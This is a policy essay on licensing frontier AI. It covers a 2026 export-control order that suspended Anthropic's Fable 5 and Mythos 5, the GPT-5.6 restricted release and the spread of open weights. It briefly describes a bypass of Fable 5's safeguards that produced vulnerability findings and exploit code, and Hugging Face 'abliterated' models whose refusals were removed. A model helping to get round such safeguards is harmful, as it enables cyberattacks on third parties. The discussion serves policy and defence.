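Companies that support regulation may want to burden their rivals, but they may also believe that the rules are needed, or prefer one set of rules to fifty. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill, and OpenAI wants the very similar laws of California, New York and Illinois to become a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, trade groups that represent several of the largest technology companies, opposed the Illinois bill. If auditing mainly benefited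 big companies, these groups would probably have supported the bill.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a law needn't treat every applicant alike. Illinois exempts developers with $500 million or less in revenue from its audits, and can charge larger ones for the cost of running the law. The exemption helps start-ups, although a small company could also build a dangerous model. *Certified Safe* recommends strict rules on information and personnel to protect competition, since officials who see every developer's secrets could take them to a rival.

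Other industries give only rough evidence of how much licensing keeps newcomers out. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and every new type needs certification. But designing an airliner costs billions of dollars, so there might be few manufacturers even without certification. American trucking has light entry checks and tens of thousands of new companies a year, but starting a trucking company takes little more than a truck. Oklo's long review is closer to what critics fear, because Oklo was a start-up and a larger company might have written a better application.

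### Asking for tests that do not exist

Critics also object that nobody yet knows how to do the tests a licence would require. Trade groups similarly called Illinois's audit rule premature, saying there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that everyone has until 2028 to develop them, that the law gives people a reason to do so, and that the audit is modest.

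That argument is a good defence of the Illinois audit but a weak one for a licence, because a licensing authority has to judge the model itself and safety benchmarks are still contested, a point conceded in the same reply. Illinois legislators avoided the hardest questions by giving auditors an easier task, so a good audit report is weak evidence that a model is safe.

*Certified Safe* supports licensing but concedes much of this objection. Its urgent recommendations include developing better evaluation techniques and starting to define when a model is ready for release. It considers both necessary for effective approval later. A government that followed this advice would pay for research on testing now and begin refusing models only when the tests were good enough. But people could argue for years about whether the tests were good enough, while developers released more powerful models.

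An authority can refuse a licence to a developer that won't let testers examine the version it plans to release, or that stores the model's weights on a poorly protected server. Officials can check both without knowing how to measure a model's tendency to deceive people. Licensing could begin with requirements like these and add tests of the model's behaviour as researchers learn which tests are reliable.

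An authority could also simply require "adequate" safety and let each developer propose how to demonstrate it. Schuett and colleagues advise starting with broad principles. They assume that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty, and acknowledge that more detailed rules might be better if they can't. A company with hundreds of lawyers can probably cope with a vague standard, but a start-up may spend its last money on the wrong tests, so a standard without settled tests could favour the largest companies. Early written agreements on tests, like those the FDA makes with drug companies, would reduce this risk.

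## The permission system that appeared in the United States in 2026

While Congress was debating licensing bills, the Trump administration began deciding when some frontier models could reach customers. Because it had no AI licensing law, it used an export-control law from 2018, a voluntary review programme and private requests to companies.

### A voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities revived the debate about licensing. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. A law firm's overview on Mondaq wrongly calls this model Mythos 5, the name of a later model released in June.

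President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order on AI and security. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models. A developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners," and could help officials choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify.

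The order gave officials no power to stop a release, whatever they found in those 30 days. It also barred using its section on frontier models to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

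The ban on licensing applied only to one section of the order, and another section preserved agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

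At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Commerce has fairly regularly used them to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic applied to foreign nationals worldwide, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

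The letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026), required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement would last "until further notice." Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

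Lutnick gave little explanation in his letter. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

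Officials gave the press a different reason. One told Axios that the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which reports these remarks, argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that Anthropic could obey its order only by shutting the model down. This is plausible, because a ban on foreign users would not protect government computers from American criminals.

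### How serious the bypass was

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it identified several vulnerabilities. In its first statement, Anthropic described these as minor and already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

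Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If these findings are right, the bypass was a poor reason for the order. In the earlier formula for deciding whether to delay a model, *c* is the share of the risk that would remain because other developers supply something similar. Here *c* would be close to one, so removing Fable 5 would have prevented almost none of the risk.

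But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Officials may also have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what another bypass might allow. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and said that only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. If a bypass removed all of those safeguards, *c* would be much lower.

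The order could have been justified even if officials thought such a bypass unlikely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Fable 5 was worth $10 million a day to its users, so that 18 days without it cost them $180 million. If a serious bypass would have caused $20 billion in damage, the order was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that damage by more than 0.9 percentage points. Weak evidence could therefore have justified a short emergency order, but Lutnick's order had no end date.

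Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model resist every bypass, so applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." That is a good objection to removing a model because of any bypass at all, but officials still need to know which ones should count. Anthropic later proposed scoring each bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
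- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. A licensing authority could adopt a scale like this, but it should do the scoring itself or have independent testers do it.

### How the controls ended

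Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June with a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, presumably because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the public. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

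He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic announced that day that users would get Fable 5 back on 1 July, and on 1 July it confirmed that it had restored access. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public shutdown slightly longer. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) instead gives 30 June as the date Fable 5 returned to the public.

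By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, and reported that it stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If they thought this of the old safeguards too, it is less clear why the public had to wait for the new ones.

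Anthropic also made promises about future models. It would give the government earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work with official testers, supply computing power for their research, and quickly report serious bypasses. Some of this continued existing work. The promises resemble licence conditions, except that Anthropic didn't say what would happen if it broke one. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could hardly work out from this what its own model would need for approval.

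### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only to a small group of customers. The company said it had shown the government what the models could do and was limiting the release at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, includes these statements and quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

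Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the first customers as "government-approved." OpenAI said only that it had told the government who they were. Either way, officials influenced who could use a commercial product and when.

No law required OpenAI to wait, but Commerce had just forced a competitor to withdraw a model with 90 minutes' notice, and OpenAI had reason to avoid the same treatment. A sudden shutdown may cost a company more per day than a postponed launch because customers already depend on the product. If an 18-day shutdown costs five times as much per day, accepting a 12-day delay is cheaper when it avoids more than a 13% chance of a shutdown. A company may therefore treat a request almost like an order, even if officials never make a threat.

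Whether these steps amounted to licensing depends on whether a company could lawfully proceed if officials did nothing. After 12 June Anthropic could not lawfully serve foreign users until Commerce acted, so the letter imposed a licence in the full sense. OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 without an answer from officials. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amounted to one.

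The administration finished the review framework in early August. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so a ban on sharing could remove a useful outside check.

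Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer could train its model to do well or badly on tests it had seen. They have less reason to hide which companies the framework covers, how long a review lasts, and what happens afterwards.

### The accord of September

In late September Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Companies don't have to wait for an official's approval before releasing a model. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

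Officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December and set the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. These deadlines come from a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

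On this timetable, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas" and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a sensible aim after the break-ins of 2026. But the signatories had not fully defined those areas, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The deadlines are promises, so a company that misses one will not be breaking the law.

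### Whether using a model is exporting it

In his first letter, Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

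Both apply to exports, and it isn't obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything. Sending the weights abroad would probably have been an export. But Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its users never receive the weights.

To cover foreign nationals inside the United States, the government also needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to such a person as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering questions is probably not a release. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

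Commerce had taken a similar view of remote software for years. Writing on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the department's website in 2026. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this authority now. The bill is modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt about an existing power.

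The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, selling them to a foreign laboratory resembles exporting technology more than renting out accounting software does. But an office worker in Toronto who asks for help with a contract isn't copying the model. A rule against distillation could limit how many questions each customer asks instead of excluding every foreigner.

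The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. Detailed instructions for building a weapon might qualify. But the Harvard essay points out that Lutnick's letter restricted entire models and didn't name any controlled items that their answers would help someone make. Even so, Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

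The order's breadth is harder to defend. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a Russian officer and a Canadian nurse. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. The risk that a Russian officer could pose as a Canadian online would be a weak justification, because he could also pose as an American, and the letter left Americans free to use the models.

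In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). These steps would presumably have taken far longer than the three days between the models' release and the order.

### The lawsuit that the withdrawal overtook

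Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of challenging the order in court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, and Fable 5 was integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export law, and that the model's answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

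Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which restored Legion's access and left the judge no order to vacate. Federal courts normally dismiss a case as moot once the dispute is over, although a plaintiff can sometimes continue if the government could easily repeat the action. Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick had reserved the right to change the requirements.

The withdrawal therefore left the main legal question open, and Commerce could use the same theory against another developer. If it withdraws each order within weeks, it may never have to defend the theory before a judge. Developers could bring stronger cases than their customers could, but they have to keep working with the officials they would be suing.

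### The differences from an ordinary licence

The table compares the two interventions of June with the kind of licence described in earlier sections.

| | A well-designed licence | The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | The GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published before anyone applies | None published | None published |
| Evidence | The applicant's tests and outside checks, before release | An outside report of a bypass, after release | A preview of the models' capabilities, before release |
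| Reasons | Written and specific | A general risk of foreign military use, without supporting facts | Unspecified security concerns, in press accounts |
| Deadline | A fixed time for officials to decide | About 90 minutes for Anthropic, none for officials | None published |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a court | A customer's lawsuit, overtaken by the withdrawal | No formal decision to appeal |

The improvised system was at least fast. Commerce and Anthropic agreed on a repair and restored the models in under three weeks, far less time than the NRC spent on Oklo's reactor. But this took intense daily talks between the company and the government. Officials could hardly negotiate that closely with every developer, and a start-up might not get their attention.

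The order also came at a bad time for customers. If Commerce had objected before 9 June, nobody would yet have built a business on Fable 5. Officials could have raised concerns in the weeks before launch, when Anthropic gave the government a chance to test the safeguards. But they couldn't have known about the Amazon report then, and even a good licensing system would sometimes have to suspend a model after approving it.

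Foreign customers had the most reason to worry. Companies in countries such as Germany and Japan learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight because of a letter they weren't allowed to read. Some of them may turn to Chinese or open-weight models, over which American officials have less control.

### The Pentagon dispute

Because Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, some people suspected that Commerce had acted to punish the company. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

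In late February and early March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. When Commerce singled out Anthropic's models three months later, Transformer found it hard to tell whether the administration was acting for safety or trying to crush a company it disliked.

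Two courts have since ruled on the Pentagon's actions. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record that the government had to submit to justify its actions as "slim."

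On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a 2018 law on government purchasing (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. They explained that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own work but didn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

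Both cases concerned the Pentagon's designations, not Lutnick's letter. Lin's ruling makes retaliation by Commerce somewhat easier to believe, because it found that another department had punished the same company a few months earlier. Commerce also imposed no controls on other models, although Anthropic said they could do everything described in the Amazon report. But the report came from outside the government, Commerce lifted the controls in 18 days, and officials asked OpenAI to limit its model too. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Commerce retaliated. Published criteria would have helped Commerce as well as Anthropic, because Commerce could have used them to show that it would treat any other developer the same way.

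### What the critics wanted instead

Many critics of the June order wanted the government to be able to block models, but under a law written for that purpose, as in the stalled Senate draft. Anthropic said this power should come from a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Transformer agreed that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the June system arbitrary because it involved no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

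The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It worries that without such a law, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders can't rule them out if the list of trusted partners is secret.

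Rasser puts more emphasis on proportionate remedies. He wants a standard way to evaluate the security risks of frontier models, and responses between doing nothing and shutting a model down. In June, for example, officials might have given Anthropic a week to block the Amazon technique and restricted Fable 5's security-related functions to vetted users in the meantime. People who used the model to write letters or study chemistry could then have kept using it. But this approach would have been difficult under Lutnick's legal theory, because an export rule concerns who receives an item, and the danger here depended on what people did with it.

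Others want no permission system at all, which remained the administration's official position. In the June executive order, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." In May 2025 his Commerce Department had abandoned export controls on model weights, partly on the grounds that they would have held back American innovation. Opponents of licensing could also argue from the June episode that if officials could shut down a widely used product in 90 minutes with a power Congress wrote for other purposes, they might do much worse with one designed for AI.

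But rejecting a licensing law wouldn't take away the power that Commerce already claims. To prevent another order like the one in June, opponents of licensing would need a court to reject that claim or Congress to limit the department's export powers.

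## Whether a licence can reach software that is copied

In June 2026 a government letter could end public access to Fable 5 within hours because none of Anthropic's customers had a copy of the model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter it received three days later would have achieved very little. Anthropic could have stopped offering the weights, but people in dozens of countries would already have had copies.

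### Objects that officials can seize

Licensing guns, explosives and nuclear reactors depends on their physical properties. A rifle costs money to make and is in one place at a time, and when police take it, its owner no longer has it. Explosives are used up, and a nuclear reactor can't be hidden or moved. Officials can therefore count these objects, record who has them, and enforce a refusal by seizing them.

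The file of weights for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. It fits on a portable drive, and a fast home internet connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so its holder may never notice.

A recall of software works only if it finds every copy, because anyone who still has one can make more. If police find 99% of 1,000 illegal rifles, ten are left, but if they find 99% of 1,000 illegal copies of a model, anyone with one of the remaining ten can make a thousand more by the next day. If officials had an independent 99% chance of finding each copy, their chance of finding all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000.

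A licence can still work when the information behind a product is public. Anyone can read the formula of a new medicine in its patent, but making the pills takes a factory, and pharmacies won't stock an unapproved drug. Running a copied model also takes equipment, but a licence is harder to enforce there because people buy and rent the same computers for many other reasons.

### Copyright licences and public licences

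Most people who use software don't own it but have a copyright licence, which lets them run it on terms the owner chose. The owner can sell exceptions to those terms, or ignore a breach if suing would cost too much. A government licence is meant to protect people who never agreed to any terms, such as the patients of a hospital that a hacker might attack, and the licensing authority can enforce it whether or not the software's owner cares. A company may need both licences, since it could have the owner's permission to use a model that the government has banned, or the government's permission to use one that it has no right to copy.

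Developers usually publish weights under a copyright licence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, classes some open-weight models as unrestricted and others, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, as restricted in use. Meta's licences for its Llama models require a user who breaks the terms to stop using the model and delete it. If the user is a well-known company, Meta can sue, and a court can order the company to comply. But Meta first has to discover the breach, and the file keeps working until someone deletes it. The terms also won't deter people who are already willing to commit serious crimes.

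It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, because a training process produces the numbers and no human author chooses them. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the licence terms may not bind someone who got the file from a friend and never agreed to them.

### Who has the weights

Refusing or withdrawing a licence works well for a hosted model, because the provider can leave the model off or switch it off. After a withdrawal, though, users still have any attack code the model wrote for them, and a rival may have already used the model's answers to train its own.

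A developer may also share its weights under contract with a few other firms, such as cloud companies that run the model for their own customers. A licence could name every holder, set the same security rules for all of them, and require them to delete the weights if the authority withdraws permission. But if each holder has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five holders and 64% with fifty. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might in future be released only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are now.

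In February 2023, Meta offered a model called LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted the model's weights as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file directly from one another.

**Published weights.** Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but copies of LLaMA kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running small versions on laptops. The weights of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 were public from the start. Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people's copies remained there. A government order might have persuaded more websites to cooperate in these cases, but it wouldn't have reached the copies on private computers.

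Refusing permission before release is therefore the only reliable way to keep a model's weights from spreading. Even the industry's main defence of open models, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that the developer can't control weights after releasing them. The developer can't, for example, make users install a safer version.

An authority should also judge open-weight models more strictly than hosted ones, because users can remove the safeguards. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that developers should not leave safeguards out just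 because users can remove them. He is right about ordinary users, few of whom will bother to do so. But the people an authority worries about most will, so it should test the model with its refusals removed and approve publication only if that version is safe enough.

The weights of a model that the authority has refused remain on the developer's computers, where they can be stolen. If those computers are badly protected, a refusal may keep the model from honest customers while a foreign spy agency uses it, so the security rules that *Certified Safe* would impose before training also matter after a refusal. A spy agency would probably keep a stolen model to itself, which limits the number of copies, but a thief who published it would leave the authority in the same position as if the developer had published it.

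An American authority can't refuse a licence to a Chinese company that publishes its model weights without applying for one. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's figures for spring 2026 came from Chinese companies, so this is already the usual situation. SiliconANGLE reports that the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have banned American companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also raised the possibility of sanctions. Both measures would mainly affect law-abiding Americans.

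MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical dangers, using access to the American market as leverage. There is some reason to think Chinese developers would listen. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the delay was voluntary, so it doesn't show that Z.ai would let anyone refuse it permission to publish.

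### What a ban can reach after release

Once weights are public, a government can still regulate the businesses that help people find, run or sell the model.

| Where the rule applies | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher | Companies that want to keep doing business in the country | Existing copies, and people who publish anonymously |
| Download sites | Casual users, and companies that want a lawful source | Torrents, foreign sites and disguised copies |
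| Cloud providers | Firms that sell access to the model | Customers who quietly load it onto a rented computer, and foreign providers |
| Chip suppliers | New buyers of many powerful chips | Chips already sold, and models that run on home computers |
| Commercial deployers | Businesses that build the model into products | Criminals, spies and private users |

A penalty for the publisher comes too late to stop the copies, but the prospect of one may deter other companies from publishing without permission. Download sites can act on an order within minutes. They can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing just one of the billions of numbers in the file produces a different fingerprint, so sites would also have to look for models that are nearly the same.

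Critics say a ban would stop only honest users. MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument against gun control, and that gun bans have still made the public safer. He thinks bad actors would struggle without download sites like Hugging Face or cloud companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The gun comparison is imperfect because one hidden copy of a model can supply any number of people, while an illegal gun arms only one person at a time. Still, the inconvenience of finding a copy would deter some people.

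How much harm a ban prevents depends on who would otherwise cause it. Suppose a ban would prevent 90% of the harm from casual users but only 10% of the harm from skilled criminals. If each group would otherwise cause half the harm, the ban would prevent half of the total. If casual users would cause only 5% of the harm, the ban would prevent 14% of the total. A ban would therefore probably do more against common fraud than against a carefully planned attack on a power grid.

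A rule would probably be most useful if it applied to cloud providers. Companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks offer published models to their own customers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A firm that runs the model itself can watch for misuse and close accounts, restoring some of the control the developer gave up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that the firms providing access are often best placed to deal with misuse. But a provider that only rents out computers usually doesn't know what its customers run on them, and most customers would object to an inspection.

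Lawfare mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If the liability covered every Chinese model, hosts would drop the harmless ones along with the dangerous ones. Listing particular models that had failed a test would make more sense.

Chips resemble rifles more than any other part of AI does, because they are scarce physical objects that officials can count and seize. But they are also general-purpose, so a seller can't tell whether a buyer will run a banned model or a weather forecast. Controlling chips also quickly becomes less effective at restricting any given level of AI ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. A criminal who can afford a larger computer doesn't have to wait that long.

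Export controls have a more basic problem with published weights, because a file posted on the open internet is available everywhere at once. The US export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration soon abandoned, covered some closed weights but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. Just Security argues that applying such controls to open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users were, and would do little about domestic misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful, but only about controls at the right chokepoints.

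### Software that authorities already license

Governments do license some kinds of software successfully, even though people can copy them.

Section 41 of Britain's Gambling Act 2005 makes it an offence for a business to make, supply, install or adapt software for online gambling without an operating licence. It exempts companies that only provide the communications network over which someone else supplies the software. Licensed gambling sites must get their software from licensed suppliers. A thief who copies a roulette program can't make money from it without players, a way to take payments and somewhere to advertise. Illegal casinos still exist, but most of the market is licensed because customers want to be sure a site will pay their winnings.

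A licence can allow for frequent updates. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a medical device together with a plan that describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. An AI authority could do the same for a hosted model that its developer updates every few weeks. The arrangement works for medical devices because hospitals buy from manufacturers they can identify and sue, and seldom have any reason to run an unapproved copy.

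UN Regulation 156, which the European Union and Japan apply, covers software updates for vehicles. A car manufacturer must show officials that it has a reliable system for managing updates to get a certificate, which lasts up to three years. Before each update, it must check whether the change affects any part of the car that officials have approved and, if so, request a new approval. It must also protect updates against tampering. The software is useful only inside a car, which has a number plate and goes in for inspections.

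The software in all three fields depends on something that nobody can copy, such as paying customers, a hospital's trust or the car itself. A company that sells an AI product also needs customers, so a licence could control most of the commercial market, even for open-weight models. But someone who wants to break into a computer network needs only the weights, a computer and a target. The update plans also depend on a manufacturer that controls the updates. People who modify published weights haven't agreed to any such plan and may be anonymous.

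### How long a refusal lasts

Even a perfectly enforced refusal is effective only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Epoch has measured this delay with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 scored by Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier.

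In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. It tested each model on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that the model had to break into step by step. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the main network exercise, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such exercises and couldn't tell whether a model stopped for lack of hacking skill or planning ability.

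The tests used to measure how far open models lag behind differ too much to show clearly whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch put the gap for hacking at six to seven months, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. On its general index, Epoch's estimate grew from about three months in October 2025 to four.

A single test can mislead. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known security flaws, which would suggest there is no gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers prepare for them. If that also applied to Epoch's index, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it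 probably underestimated them slightly.

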